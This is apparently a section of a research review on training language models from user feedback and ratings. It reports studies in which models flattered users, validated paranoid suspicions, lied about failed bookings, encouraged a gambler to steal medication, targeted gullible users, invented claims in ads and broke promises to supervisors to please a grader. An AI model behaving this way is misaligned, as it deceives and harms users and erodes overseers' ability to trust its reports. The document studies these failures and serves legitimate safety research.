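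Severe cases were rare. The most common, in which Claude could seriously distort someone's view of reality, appeared in about one in 1,300 conversations (0.076%). Moderate or severe cases of any kind made up about 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle, but less than 1% of those on software. Anthropic notes that the people involved usually sought Claude's guidance actively and repeatedly. When some users who suspected a plot against them asked "am I crazy?", Claude answered with words like "CONFIRMED", and they then brought it more suspicions.

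In a separate set of user-rated conversations, those with moderate or severe potential for this kind of harm got a higher share of thumbs-up than average. Some of the difference may come from the subject, since people who have just talked about a break-up may be more inclined to press thumbs-up than people fixing a spreadsheet, whatever Claude said. The researchers also tested a reward model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers, and it too sometimes gave the more disempowering answer a higher score.

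According to The Decoder, approval fell below average when there were signs that users had followed Claude's advice or moral verdicts. Some users sent a message that Claude had drafted, then came back to say "it wasn't me" or "I should have listened to my own intuition". If this pattern is real, developers could get much better feedback by waiting until people have seen the results.

But part of the drop comes from how the researchers identified harm. They often relied on the user expressing regret in the same conversation, and people who regret taking advice are unlikely to give it a thumbs-up. Users who sent Claude's message and were delighted with the result wouldn't be in this group, nor would those who regretted it and never came back. The ratings also came from different conversations, so they don't show the same person changing their mind about the same answer.

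Waiting to collect a rating doesn't help if the user never discovers the mistake. The Decoder reports that approval did not drop for conversations in which users had adopted false beliefs. *Who's in Charge?* describes people who ended relationships or confronted supposed conspirators after Claude had encouraged their suspicions. Most of them still believed what it had told them, and one user thanked Claude for "saving the day". Such people would probably rate the conversation just as positively a month later.

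The share of rated conversations with moderate or severe potential for harm also appeared to rise between late 2024 and late 2025. Sharma and colleagues can't say why. Claude may have changed, people may have come to trust it with more personal matters, or a different set of people may have started rating conversations.

### Raters who become harder to please

People might also get better at rating AI with experience. Researchers can look for this on Chatbot Arena because the same models stayed on the site for months. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, studied 1.26 million votes from May 2023 to August 2024 on pairs of models that hadn't changed. Voters could choose either answer, call a tie or say both were bad.

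For the same pair of models, the share of "both are bad" votes averaged 17.1% over the whole period and rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. In fourteen pairs that met often in both years, it rose from 15.5% to 23.3%. The same voters became harsher over time (as far as network addresses can identify them), and people who joined later were harsher from their first vote. Harder questions didn't explain the rise, as far as the researchers could measure difficulty. They think better models had raised everyone's expectations. Across the whole site, which kept adding new models, the share rose only from 19.4% to 20.6%.

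Voters may have become pickier without becoming harder to flatter. Throughout 2024, the stronger model in each pair won the same share of decisive votes, so people's choices between two answers stayed stable while their opinion of both fell. The records don't include the answers, so they don't show what people had become pickier about. Voters could have come to expect better code, for example, and still liked agreement as much as before.

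The change affects how developers should read a thumbs-up, because users judge each answer against what they have come to expect. A thumbs-up was easier to earn in 2023 than in 2024, so it meant less. A model that stays the same will seem to get worse, and a company that responds by training harder on approval would be correcting a decline that never happened. Chen and colleagues suggest keeping a few old models in use as a reference, so that developers can tell a change in the raters from a change in the product.

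### Who is asked, how and when

A thumbs-up in a chatbot combines the conditions that seem to favour flattery most. Users are rating advice about their own problems, and they usually do so before acting on it. The rating also has no set criterion, so it can mean "this is correct" or "this made me feel better".

A developer could change each of these. An accountant could rate the advice about the café. The owner could answer a more specific question, such as whether the chatbot missed any costs, and answer it after three months in business. Each change has a drawback. The accountant doesn't know how much the owner would mind losing her savings. A specific question requires someone to guess in advance what might be wrong. By the time the owner has three months of accounts, the company may have replaced the model.

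It is also unclear how much these changes would achieve. Even the Community Alignment annotators were close to indifferent. They preferred the less agreeable answer by only 2.3 points on invalid moral claims, and by at most 7.7 points in any large category, for unsupported claims that users made about themselves. Hard training can turn a slight preference for correction into a strong habit, but a slight change in the raters or their instructions could then reverse it.

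So far, the evidence for these influences comes mostly from comparing datasets that differ in several ways at once. A cleaner experiment would show the same answers to the people who asked for them and to strangers, vary the question raters are asked, and ask everyone again after a month. It would cost little compared with training a model and would show which of these changes is worth making.

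## Training experiments in which learning from users helped

A vote between two answers shows which one a user preferred, but not what was wrong with the other. Users often explain the problem in their next message. Since 2019, researchers have trained chatbots on such replies, and most report improvements, usually in helpfulness, instruction following or matching a style that users wanted.

### A chatbot that asked for corrections

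In *Learning from Dialogue after Deployment*, Hancock, Bordes and colleagues (2019) built a chatbot that made small talk with paid crowdworkers and estimated their satisfaction from their replies. If someone seemed satisfied, the bot saved their reply as an example of what a person might say at that point. If they wrote something like "What are you talking about?", the bot apologized and asked what it should have said instead. Using people's reactions was a much better way to catch mistakes than having the bot ask for help whenever it was unsure.

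The researchers gave the bot 20 possible replies and measured how often it picked the one a person had actually given in a chat with another person. A version first trained on 20,000 examples of human conversation improved from 30.3% to 39.7% after training on 120,000 examples from the bot's own chats. A version that started with 131,000 examples improved only from 44.7% to 46.3%. Training on one answer to the bot's question helped about as much as training on three ordinary replies, even though many of these answers were instructions or suggestions that the bot couldn't have used word for word.

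Training the bot to repeat its own replies made it worse, even when the training used only replies that seemed to have satisfied people. This isn't surprising, because the test rewarded sounding like a person, and a claim to be human, like Cleverbot's, would have scored well on it.

### Helpful users and trolls

Unlike the public, Hancock's crowdworkers were told to chat naturally. Ju, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Learning from data in the mixed adversarial non-adversarial case*, studied how to learn from a crowd that includes trolls. They trained a small program on about 200 examples, which simulated users had labelled safe or unsafe, to recognize offensive messages. The program got 4% of test messages wrong when the users were honest, and 31% wrong when half of them were trolls who gave the wrong label 80% of the time.

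The best filter brought the error down to 12%. It trained the program on part of the data, had it predict the remaining labels, and counted how often each user disagreed with the predictions. It threw out all labels from users who disagreed too often, along with any suspicious labels from the other users. Checking each label without considering who had supplied it left the error at 19%. Trolls tend to mislabel repeatedly, so their other labels help to identify them.

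The filter failed against trolls who submitted only subtly offensive messages and labelled them all safe, raising the error from 21% to 28%. No honest user had labelled messages of this kind, so the program had nothing to compare the trolls' labels with.

This kind of filter also has a drawback for learning values, because it treats disagreement with what the program has learned from everybody as a sign of bad faith. Someone who objects to an insult that most users tolerate would look like a troll. The filter can protect a system from a malicious minority, but it may also remove the people who could correct mistakes the majority doesn't notice.

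### BlenderBot learns from the public

Meta then retrained BlenderBot 3 on its public conversations. The training took place in large batches (*BlenderBot 3*, 2022). *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions* (Xu, Ju and colleagues, 2023) describes the result, BlenderBot 3x.

Software flagged about three in ten participants as being abusive or trying to provoke the bot. Independent crowdworkers rated 83% of the bot's messages as good, but only 66% of the public's. When the researchers trained a smaller version of the bot to imitate the public's messages, its replies got worse.

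Users' ratings were more useful than their conversation, though still unreliable. Crowdworkers approved of 90% of the replies that users had liked, but also of 46% of those that users had marked as inappropriate. A reward model trained on 94,000 user reactions agreed with the crowdworkers about 81% of the time. One trained on 23,000 crowdworker ratings agreed 89% of the time, and adding the user reactions barely improved it. The comparison favours the crowdworkers because their ratings were also the standard, but it shows that much of the judgement in this "learning from users" came from paid raters.

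The researchers used the reward model to sort the bot's past replies into good and bad, then trained the bot to produce more of the good ones and fewer of the bad ones. They repeated this with replies from the improved bot. Over three rounds, the share of replies that crowdworkers called good rose from 85.3% to 94.4%, and the share they called inappropriate fell from 1.3% to 0.4%. These figures come from 213 harmless conversations. When Meta put the new version online, users also liked more of its messages (3.5%, up from 2.1%) and disliked slightly fewer (1.4%, down from 1.6%).

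The same training did not make the bot safer with hostile users. In the most hostile conversations, the smaller version gave a safe reply 64% of the time before training and 60% afterwards, even though the reward model had learned from examples of unsafe messages. The researchers solved this by writing replies themselves in which the bot said that a subject was sensitive and suggested another. They trained the bot to give these replies, but not in harmless conversations. Its replies were then safe more than 99% of the time, according to an automatic classifier.

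This is a success for learning after deployment, because the public's conversations exposed failures that earlier safety data had missed. But Meta, rather than the public, decided what a good reply would be in those situations.

### How a complaint changes the weights

BlenderBot's training labeled each reply only as good or bad. Newer methods also use what users say is wrong with a reply. *OpenClaw-RL* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes such a system for OpenClaw, a personal agent that runs on its user's computer.

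Suppose a user asks the agent to update the budget, and it opens a file called "budget-old" when there is also one called "budget-new". The user types "no, I meant the other file". The system would process this roughly as follows:

1. It stores the conversation, the agent's action and the user's next message.
2. A judge, which is also a language model, reads the message several times and votes +1, −1 or 0 on the agent's action each time. The majority here is −1.
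3. The judge decides whether the message contains a usable correction. If so, it writes a short hint, such as "open budget-new, not budget-old". "Thanks, looks good" would produce a score but no hint.
4. The system adds the hint to the original request and recalculates how likely the agent would have been to choose each word.
5. An update moves the agent's probabilities without the hint toward its probabilities with the hint. The score of −1 also makes the original action less likely.

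The signal for each word is the natural logarithm of the ratio of its probability with the hint to its probability without it. Say the hint reduces the probability of "old" from 0.6 to 0.1 and raises that of "new" from 0.3 to 0.8. The signal is then ln(0.1/0.6), or −1.79, for "old" and ln(0.8/0.3), or 0.98, for "new". Words that the hint doesn't affect get a signal near zero. In their experiments with personal agents, Wang and colleagues limited each signal to between −1 and 1, so "old" would get −1. This stops extreme values from destabilizing training.

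It isn't obvious what the agent should learn from this exchange. It could learn to prefer newer files, which would be wrong whenever somebody wants last year's budget, or it could learn to ask which file the user means. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) had a model check whether real complaints should affect the answer for everyone who asks the same question. The model classified only 48% of them that way. If someone asks for a pasta recipe and then says it should be vegan, that is a good reason to change their recipe, but other people who ask for pasta recipes may not want vegan ones.

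*Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* uses no judge and treats the user's whole follow-up message as the hint. In its example, a user asks for a yes or no answer on whether water is wet, gets a full sentence, and complains, "I said YES or NO only."

The researchers trained four small models this way on 14,000 real conversations with ChatGPT. On AlpacaEval, where an AI judge compares a model's answers with those of a reference model, Qwen3-8B's win rate rose from 49.3% to 51.9%. The smaller Qwen3-4B improved from 37.9% to 46.1%, but its score on a set of hard maths and coding problems fell from 9.0 to 7.8. Most other changes were small improvements.

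This method relies on the model giving a better answer after it has read the complaint, which is a safe assumption when the user wanted one word and got four. But Sharma and colleagues found that assistants often abandon correct answers when a user merely doubts them. If a user insists that antibiotics cure colds, the model may give in, and training on that response would teach it to agree before anyone has insisted. The benchmarks used to test the method covered instruction-following, maths, coding, writing and general knowledge, and none of them would reveal this problem. The paper also proves that, under idealized assumptions, the method maximizes the hidden reward of the user who wrote the message. This means that if the user mainly wants agreement, the method will train the model to agree.

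### Learning a user's style

Wang and colleagues tested their system on three simulated users who worked on the same school maths problems. A student wanted homework answers without bold text, numbered lists or other signs that an AI had written them. A teaching assistant wanted grading comments at least 100 tokens long (a token is a word or part of one), and a teacher wanted warm phrases such as "well done!" None of them mentioned these preferences in their first message. The system passed the test when its first answer suited the user in three sessions in a row.

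Retraining was faster than memory only when the three users shared a model. It then needed about 10 sessions on average, while the two systems that used memory needed about 15. When each user had their own model, both approaches needed about 15.

The system was clearly good at learning what people asked for. But the student was trying to hide the use of AI from the teacher, who relied on the same model, and helping with this counted as an improvement by the experiment's measure. On reflection, the teacher would surely disagree, and by the time of the exam perhaps the student would too.

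These users were also language models playing a part, and their preferences never changed. Simulation can still be informative, since *UserRL* (2025) reports that agents trained with simulated users also did well with real people in some tests. Simulation is less useful for finding out whether people would be happy with the result.

### Learning from a million conversations

In *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025) analyzed WildChat, a public collection of more than a million conversations with ChatGPT. In 26.5% of messages, users tried to improve an earlier answer by adding feedback or detail, while in only 1.25% they expressed praise or satisfaction. After the fifth turn of a conversation, users were trying to correct an answer in 83% of messages. A developer who collects only thumbs-up ratings therefore misses most of what users say about the answers.

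Jin and colleagues had a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, rewrite its answers using these messages, then trained it to prefer the rewritten answers to the originals. They also gave it a summary of each user's tastes, drawn from their earlier conversations. OpenAI's o3 model then compared Llama's answers with ChatGPT's original ones, judging how well they followed the request and suited the user. Llama's answers won 32.5% of these comparisons before training and 52.0% afterwards.

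A control model that went through the same process, but rewrote its answers without seeing the users' complaints, won 46.3%. So most of the improvement, about 14 of the 20 points, came from the rest of the training, and about 6 points came from the complaints.

Ten people also each judged 50 turns of conversation, and they preferred the trained model to the original 73% of the time. This is better evidence than an AI judge's opinion, but the participants were judging answers to other people's requests, and they compared the trained model with the original, not with the control.

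The most persuasive result comes from mathematics, where improvement can be measured by whether answers are correct. Simulated users told the model which step of a solution was faulty, without explaining how to fix it. After the model trained on its own corrections, its average accuracy on four reasoning benchmarks rose from 26.5% to 31.8%. The gains included better accuracy on science questions, which the training hadn't covered. However, the simulated users were never wrong about where the mistake was.

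Training on conversations from 1,268 users worked better than training on the same amount of conversation from ten. This supports the case for assimilation, since it suggests that a large public has more to teach. But almost all of the benefit of training depended on the researchers discarding low-quality examples and any rewritten answer that a reward model scored below the original. Without these filters, the model improved by only 2.5 points.

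The WildChat users were reacting to ChatGPT, not to the model that later learned from them, so they could not reward or correct that model's new behavior. BlenderBot's three rounds also reused conversations from before the retraining. Ju and colleagues asked whether errors would compound or correct themselves if learning continued, but left the question open. Kongsilp's agents, which trained every night, did well for two weeks and then declined, so success over a few rounds may not last.

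### Whether complaints contain anything new

If users mostly point out mistakes that a model could find by itself, a company could have the model check its own work instead. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) found some support for this in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*. Using the content of people's feedback helped models with short questions, but not with longer and more complex ones.

Don-Yehiya and colleagues argue that the models that judge the results are at fault. They planted errors in good answers to 500 hard questions. For instance, they changed a database command for deleting inactive accounts into one that deleted every account. They then asked two models to improve the faulty answers, with or without a simulated complaint that explained how to fix the error. They repeated the test with 1,000 complaints from real conversations.

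The last column of the table covers only cases in which the complaint made the difference, so a perfect judge would score 100%:

| Errors and model | Fixed without the complaint | Fixed with the complaint | Judge preferred the fixed answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted, Gemini 3 Flash | 86% | 96% | 55% |
| Planted, Qwen3-8B | 43% | 78% | 81% |
| Real, Gemini 3 Flash | 70% | 89% | 34% |
| Real, Qwen3-8B | 26% | 53% | 54% |

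Complaints helped both models, especially the weaker one. Even a complaint that said only that something was wrong helped a little, raising the share of planted errors that Gemini 3 Flash fixed to about 90%. But the judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, often failed to prefer the corrected answer. It did worst with errors that Gemini 3 Flash couldn't fix on its own, which suggests that similar models miss similar errors. Don-Yehiya and colleagues also found that the judge favoured changes of style.

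This matters for training because developers often use a model to select which corrections to train on, as Jin and colleagues did with their reward model. Such a filter removes many bad corrections, but may also remove good ones that depend on something only the user knew. A system could then learn from a million people and still pick up mainly the judgments already built into the filter.

The result for real complaints is less certain than the one for planted errors. For real complaints, an answer counted as fixed if another AI check found that it had done what the user wanted, and human annotators agreed only weakly with these verdicts. Some users were presumably wrong, and in those cases the judge may have been right to prefer the other answer. Don-Yehiya and colleagues had models revise answers but didn't train any, though they expect the benefit to carry over to training.

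### People who try to teach values

Apart from BlenderBot's behaviour with hostile users, these experiments had little to do with values. In *User-Driven Value Alignment*, Fan, Xiao and colleagues (2024) studied people who deliberately tried to teach values to AI companions, which are chatbots that play a friend or partner. They collected 77 complaints about discriminatory remarks by companions and interviewed 20 experienced users who had tried to correct such remarks. Most of the complaints were about contempt for women. One companion had told a user that it didn't have to listen to her because she was "just a woman".

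The participants tried many remedies. Some erased the offending reply or rewrote it as an apology, and others changed the description of the companion's character. Eleven reasoned with the companion, often as they would with a child, and seven got angry. Nine gave it low ratings, one of them because "if we good users continuously improve it, other users will also benefit."

Erasing a remark usually helped only for a while. An AI companion that stepped out of character to apologize could return to the same prejudice when the story resumed. Participants thought the effects of patient explanation lasted longest, but two of them argued for hours without changing anything, and one described being mentally and physically exhausted.

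The interviews record people's impressions, mostly of short-term effects, and the researchers chose participants who had already tried to correct a companion. We therefore can't tell from them how often correction works or how many users would attempt it. But some participants put considerable effort into making a chatbot less prejudiced, even when flattery or a change of subject would have been more pleasant, and that is closer to considered judgement than a quick thumbs-up is.

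Other users push companions in the opposite direction, and participants complained about people who coaxed companions into abuse for fun. Even one person's wishes can depend on the story. A participant who objected to prejudice in general didn't mind some from a playboy character because it suited the part. A system that learned from that conversation alone could easily treat enjoyment of a character as approval of his opinions.

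It is also unclear whether these efforts affected other users' companions. Fan and colleagues didn't check whether the low ratings changed a model's weights. One participant's companion became gentler over a long series of kind conversations, but when the participant talked to the same character from a new account, it made discriminatory remarks again.

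## Training experiments in which learning from users taught deception or decline

Learning from users worked best when they could see what was wrong. In several other experiments, users couldn't see the mistake or liked an answer that harmed them, and training on their reactions made models less honest or less competent. Language models simulated nearly all of these users, so the results are better evidence of how a decline can happen than of how often it does.

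### Four ways to earn a thumbs-up

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that had already had safety training. A language model played each user and rated the chatbot's replies from 1 to 10. The researchers treated the highest-rated sixteenth of conversations as thumbs-up and the lowest-rated sixteenth as thumbs-down. Only strong reactions therefore affected the training, which is probably true of real rating buttons too. The researchers trained the chatbot to write more replies like those in the first group and fewer like those in the second, then repeated the process with the new version and more simulated users.

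The experiments used four settings. In one, users asked the chatbot to book a flight, hotel, restaurant or event. The booking tool always failed, but users couldn't see the error, and they tended to give bad ratings when the chatbot admitted it. The chatbot learned to stop mentioning the error. Sometimes it told users that the booking had gone through, and sometimes it asked for more details as if nothing had gone wrong. It also learned to discourage users from booking, for instance by asking whether they really wanted to go to New York in this weather.

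In the therapy setting, users described a temptation such as drinking, gambling or theft and clearly hoped for permission. One user, a pharmacist with a lottery habit, wondered about selling medication from work to buy more tickets. The trained chatbot told her, "You're not stealing, you're just borrowing against your future winnings." It also called the plan clever and advised her to keep an eye on the inventory.

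The users in the advice setting were undecided about something risky, such as trying cigarettes. If they went ahead, the simulation made them enjoy it and rate the rest of the conversation more highly. The chatbot learned to leave out the drawbacks, and more users went ahead. In the fourth setting, users asked about politics. The chatbot already tended to agree with them, and training made it agree strongly with even the most extreme views.

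It isn't surprising that a model learns to give users what they reward, but it is more worrying that the earlier safety training helped so little. Before the experiment, the model hardly ever encouraged theft or lied about a booking, so there was little bad behaviour for users to reward. Williams and colleagues think the training amplified subtle differences between acceptable replies, such as slightly warmer sympathy for the gambler. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds, and a model trained only on the advice conversations also lied about bookings.

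### Harm aimed at the users who rewarded it

Most people would not thank a therapist for recommending drugs, so Williams and colleagues repeated the therapy experiment with two groups of users, only one of which was gameable. Each conversation began with notes about the user, much like a chatbot's stored memory. The notes described gameable users as gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, and the others as independent. Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the chatbot learned to encourage their harmful plans while giving everyone else proper advice, as expected from the earlier calculation about 98 sensible users and 2 gameable ones.

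In another version, the notes didn't mention gullibility and differed only in saying that gameable users liked red and the others liked blue. The chatbot learned to target the users who liked red even faster than it had learned to target those described as gullible. The researchers suggest that a note calling someone gullible may make a model more careful at first.

When there were no notes and both groups opened with the same messages, the chatbot could use only the rest of the conversation to guess which users were gameable. It behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with gameable users and 20% of conversations with other users. These follow-up tests had equal numbers of each. If its guesses were no more accurate in a population with 2% gameable users, only about 7% of the people it treated harmfully would be gameable, and bad ratings from the rest would presumably outweigh the gameable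 users' good ratings.

When asked in general whether recommending drugs could ever be excusable, the trained model answered no. When the researchers had it write out its reasoning before replying to a gameable user, it almost always justified the harmful advice as good for that person. A company that searched this reasoning for bad intentions would mostly have found expressions of concern for the user, though Williams and colleagues point out that written reasoning may not reflect how a model actually arrives at an answer.

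### Remedies that partly backfired

Williams and colleagues added ordinary safety examples to each round of training. This barely reduced the harmful behaviour, even when the examples made up 75% of the training data. It did improve the model's scores on public tests of sycophancy and toxicity, but these tests were already poor at detecting the problem. Many of the harmful models scored about the same as the original model. The one trained with 2% gameable users was indistinguishable from the original on these tests, which contained none of the conversations in which it misbehaved.

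The researchers also used another model, GPT-4o-mini, to remove harmful conversations before training. This helped in several settings, but in the booking setting the chatbot stopped falsely claiming that bookings had succeeded and learned a different deception, talking people out of booking. The filter model was told that users couldn't see the errors and that hiding them was deceptive, yet it often let through discouraging remarks about the trip. This may be the worse outcome, because a traveller will discover a false confirmation at the airport but may never find out why the chatbot discouraged a trip to New York.

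In the therapy and politics settings, the filter removed most of the plainly harmful conversations, but the model still learned harmful behaviour from the borderline ones that remained. For example, if a filter lets through only mild encouragement to gamble, users can still rate the most encouraging of those replies highest.

Training on user feedback also increased harmful behaviour in three Gemma 2 models, the largest of which had 27 billion weights, so model size didn't prevent the effect. In exploratory tests with conversations of up to ten turns, training was so unstable that harm rose no further than with one or two turns. The experiment therefore doesn't demonstrate slow manipulation, such as changing what a user likes over several evenings.

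### The objection that the users were simulated

Real users might behave differently, and Williams and colleagues concede that parts of their simulation are unrealistic, such as the booking tool that always fails and the risky choices that always turn out to be fun. They say they wanted to show that such behaviour can emerge, not to measure how common it would be. The chatbot learned to target 2% of users, so the behaviour could emerge even if only a small minority of real people gave this kind of feedback. An experiment with real users would have been expensive and unethical, because it would have meant repeatedly releasing a chatbot that might encourage addicts to relapse.

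Williams and colleagues also point to a study that Wen and colleagues published at about the same time, in which training on feedback led models to mislead real human judges about factual questions and code. Those judges were outside evaluators, and Williams and colleagues expect ordinary users to be easier to exploit, because a model usually has more information about the person it is talking to than about a paid rater.

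This reply is more convincing for the booking setting than for therapy. Even a careful traveller might thank the chatbot for a flight that doesn't exist, because the error is hidden. The therapy result depends on how many people would reward encouragement to relapse and how reliably a model could recognize them, and a simulation can't establish either. Some users will also reward bad answers on purpose. *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) found with small models that even one ordinary user's votes can plant falsehoods that a model then repeats to everyone.

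### Customers who were too polite

A model can also get worse when users mean well and nothing in its training favours harm. Kongsilp ran 127 simulations of small agents that trained every night. Each simulation covered between two weeks and a year. Most of the agents worked in an online shop, where they handled 30 requests a day and regularly took an exam on 50 other requests. The exam was scored from 0 to 100.

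Agents that trained on the true outcomes rose from 13 to about 62 within a week and stayed there. Agents that judged their own work reached 55 in the first week but fell to 27 in the second. A group that judged its own work with the customer's comments in view also declined. It peaked at 52 around the sixth day, was back at its starting level of 15 by day 14, and ended the year at 5.

Nearly all of the improvement came from learning to finish a purchase. Untrained agents bought something in 19% of the exam tasks. In most of the others, they were still browsing when they reached the limit of 15 steps. After two weeks of training on true outcomes, they bought something 99% of the time, though their purchases matched the requests no better than before. The agents that collapsed bought something 4% of the time. Agents can easily learn a skill this simple from a few examples and lose it just as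 easily, so the results may not carry over to subtler skills.

Polite customers could ruin the shopping agent in one night of training. One shopper wanted loafers in size 6.5 for under $60, and the agent bought nothing. The shopper replied: "That's perfectly fine, thank you so much for trying to help me!" The model that scored customers' reactions gave this the highest score, so the agent trained on an example of buying nothing. All three agents that collapsed in this experiment had trained on between one and three such goodbyes on the first night. After that they rarely bought anything, which led to more failures that customers could respond to politely. Failures made up at least 96% of what these three agents learned from.

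The later version of the reader, which first checked whether the customer had given a clear verdict, mistook 1.0% of polite complaints and give-ups in recorded reactions for success, compared with 15.8% for the earlier version. It had an advantage on this test because its instructions included an example almost identical to the loafers shopper's goodbye. It also recognized fewer plain acceptances, 59% compared with 70%. Despite its lower rate of false successes, one of the five agents that learned from it collapsed after a single misread goodbye. The other four declined later, when they were learning from only about two conversations a day, compared with about twenty for agents with access to the true outcomes.

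Kongsilp then compared 97 of the two-week runs. Agents that trained on a larger share of failures tended to finish with lower scores, with a rank correlation of −0.81 (−1 would mean exactly opposite rankings). This is partly circular, since an agent that has already collapsed produces only failures to train on. The first night gives cleaner evidence because all the agents started at about the same level. Of the 20 agents that relied on a separate model to read reactions, seven trained on a failure that night, and six of those seven finished with a score of 3 or less. Of the other 13, all finished with at least 28 except one that never found anything to train on.

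In the customer-service test, 80% of the accepted attempts were failures that customers had thanked the agents for. The success rate of the larger agents that trained on these attempts fell from 23% to 4% in 30 days. But the rate for similar agents that trained only on true successes also fell, from 23% to 13%, and with three runs of each kind the difference between 4% and 13% could be chance. About three quarters of the true successes involved airline bookings. The agents that trained on them improved at airline bookings, from 28% to 35%, while the agents that trained on customers' thanks fell from 25% to 2%. But the agents that trained on true successes got much worse at phone support, which they had never practised. Customers' failure to notice errors clearly did damage, but training on a narrow range of tasks also did some, even with accurate feedback.

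### Winning customers, voters and followers

Companies also use AI to write for people who are not its users, such as readers of advertisements. El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, trained two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B, to write sales pitches, election statements and social media posts. Each model wrote two messages about the same product, candidate or news story. GPT-4o-mini played 20 people who each chose the message they preferred, and the model that wrote the messages was then trained on the winner. In one version, it also learned to predict the reasons the audience gave.

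GPT-4o then checked new messages for false or misleading claims. These are the results for the version that learned the audience's reasons:

| Task and model | Share of contests won against the untrained model | Misleading messages before training | Misleading messages after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Qwen | 50.5% | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales, Llama | 55.9% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections, Qwen | 53.0% | 5.7% | 7.2% |
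| Elections, Llama | 54.9% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media, Qwen | 57.5% | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media, Llama | 52.4% | 7.8% | 5.5% |

The models invented these claims despite instructions to stay truthful. One pitch advertised the "soft and flexible silicone" of a watch case whose description never mentioned silicone. A post about a bombing gave the death toll as 80 instead of 78. The audience saw only the messages, so a made-up detail brought no penalty if it made a pitch more appealing, even though nobody had rewarded falsehood as such.

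El and Zou's summary makes the trade-off look simpler than it was by pairing some gains and harms from different training methods or models. It sets a 6.3% gain in sales beside a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, but the method that produced that gain increased deception by 5.7%. It also pairs Llama's 4.9% gain in votes with Qwen's 22.3% rise in disinformation, though this doesn't exaggerate the harm, because Llama's own disinformation rose by 26.2%. The largest increase in disinformation, 188.6% alongside a 7.5% gain in engagement, does come from a single model, whose rate of false posts rose from 1.7% to 4.8%.

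When populist rhetoric and encouragement of unsafe behaviour are also counted, harm rose in 18 of 20 comparisons. Both exceptions involved Llama's social media posts, which became more popular and more accurate. So competing for approval doesn't always favour falsehood, and the effect may depend on what the model was already writing. Llama started with far more false posts than Qwen, and perhaps those posts weren't very appealing.

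Real people shared some of the simulated customers' preferences. When El and Zou showed participants pairs of sales pitches, the participants preferred the trained Llama's pitch in 520 of 925 cases (56%), close to its result with the simulated customers. The participants weren't asked to choose again after learning which claims were false.

### Whether training teaches a model to side with the grader

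A model that lies about bookings may have learned only that habit, or may have learned to seek reward in general. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) looked for the general tendency in OpenAI's o3. As mentioned earlier, they found that later versions of the model sided more with the grader, the automatic process that scores a model's work during training.

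To test the model's honesty, researchers trained one copy of it on thousands of invented memos, articles and transcripts implying that the grader rewarded finishing a task by any means, while OpenAI's leadership insisted on honesty. A second copy was trained on documents implying the opposite. Each copy then had to promise a supervisor that it would not use a certain file-editing tool, and later choose between keeping the promise and finishing its task.

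A version from late in o3's reinforcement learning broke the promise 87% of the time when it believed that the grader rewarded finishing the task, and 9% when it believed that the grader rewarded honesty. An early version broke it 40% and 24% of the time. Before reading any documents, the late version already broke the promise about as often as when it believed that finishing was rewarded, so that belief changed little. It became honest when it believed that honesty would score well, so its honesty is easy to produce but also easy to lose, for example if it decides that nobody is checking.

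The tests that made the model choose between the grader and users concerned trivial matters of coding style, such as whether to use single or double quotation marks. On average over 14 coding tests, the model shifted towards the grader, but the shift was strong in some tests and uncertain in others. The model's choices between users and leadership changed much less.

Højmark and colleagues studied one training run, mostly on short programming tasks, and the model versions they used had no safety training. Their measure may also be biased towards the grader. When they deliberately trained another model to please users, it still slightly favoured the grader on three of four tests. A constant bias wouldn't explain why o3 favoured the grader more as training went on, though vigji didn't find the same increase in Olmo 3.

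o3's grader was automatic, so this experiment can't show what happens when the score comes from users. If the same tendency developed there, a model could find new ways to exploit users who can't see its mistakes, as in the booking setting, without being trained on each one.

### Ratings given after the consequences

If the problem is that people rate advice before they know how it turned out, a developer could show them the outcome first. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested this with a shopping assistant. A customer had a requirement, such as a television with 8K resolution, and three products to choose from. Only the chatbot could see the specifications. The researchers scored the real benefit to the customer as −1 for an unsuitable purchase, 0 for no purchase, and up to 1 for a suitable purchase, depending on how cheap it was compared with the best alternative.

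In one experiment, researchers first trained Llama-2-7B on ratings that simulated customers gave right after talking to the chatbot. Satisfaction rose steadily, but the real benefit to customers fell below zero because the chatbot had learned to claim that televisions met a customer's requirement when they didn't. In hindsight simulation, the alternative method, a language model simulates what happens after the purchase, and the customer sees this before rating the chatbot. With this method, both satisfaction and real benefit rose.

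Suppose no television in the shop has 8K. If the chatbot claims that one does, the customer buys it and rates the chatbot 5 out of 5, but would give only 1 after switching the television on. If the chatbot admits that none does, the customer is mildly disappointed and gives 3, both immediately and later. The lie therefore gets a higher rating than the truth when customers rate the chatbot immediately, but a lower one when they rate it in hindsight.

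The simulated outcome doesn't need to be perfectly accurate. If one simulation in five wrongly shows an 8K picture, the lie earns an average of 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 5 = 1.8, still less than 3. Liang and colleagues' main theoretical point is that the simulator's mistakes don't depend on what the chatbot told the customer, so the chatbot gains nothing by raising the customer's hopes. But the chatbot still influences what the customer buys. If the simulator never shows a television breaking down, training could favour recommending cheap, unreliable ones.

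Liang and colleagues also tested the trained chatbots on 200 real people, half of whom used each version. These two versions started from Llama-3-8B:

| Measure | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on hindsight ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Rating straight after the conversation (out of 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome (out of 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Real benefit (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
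| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

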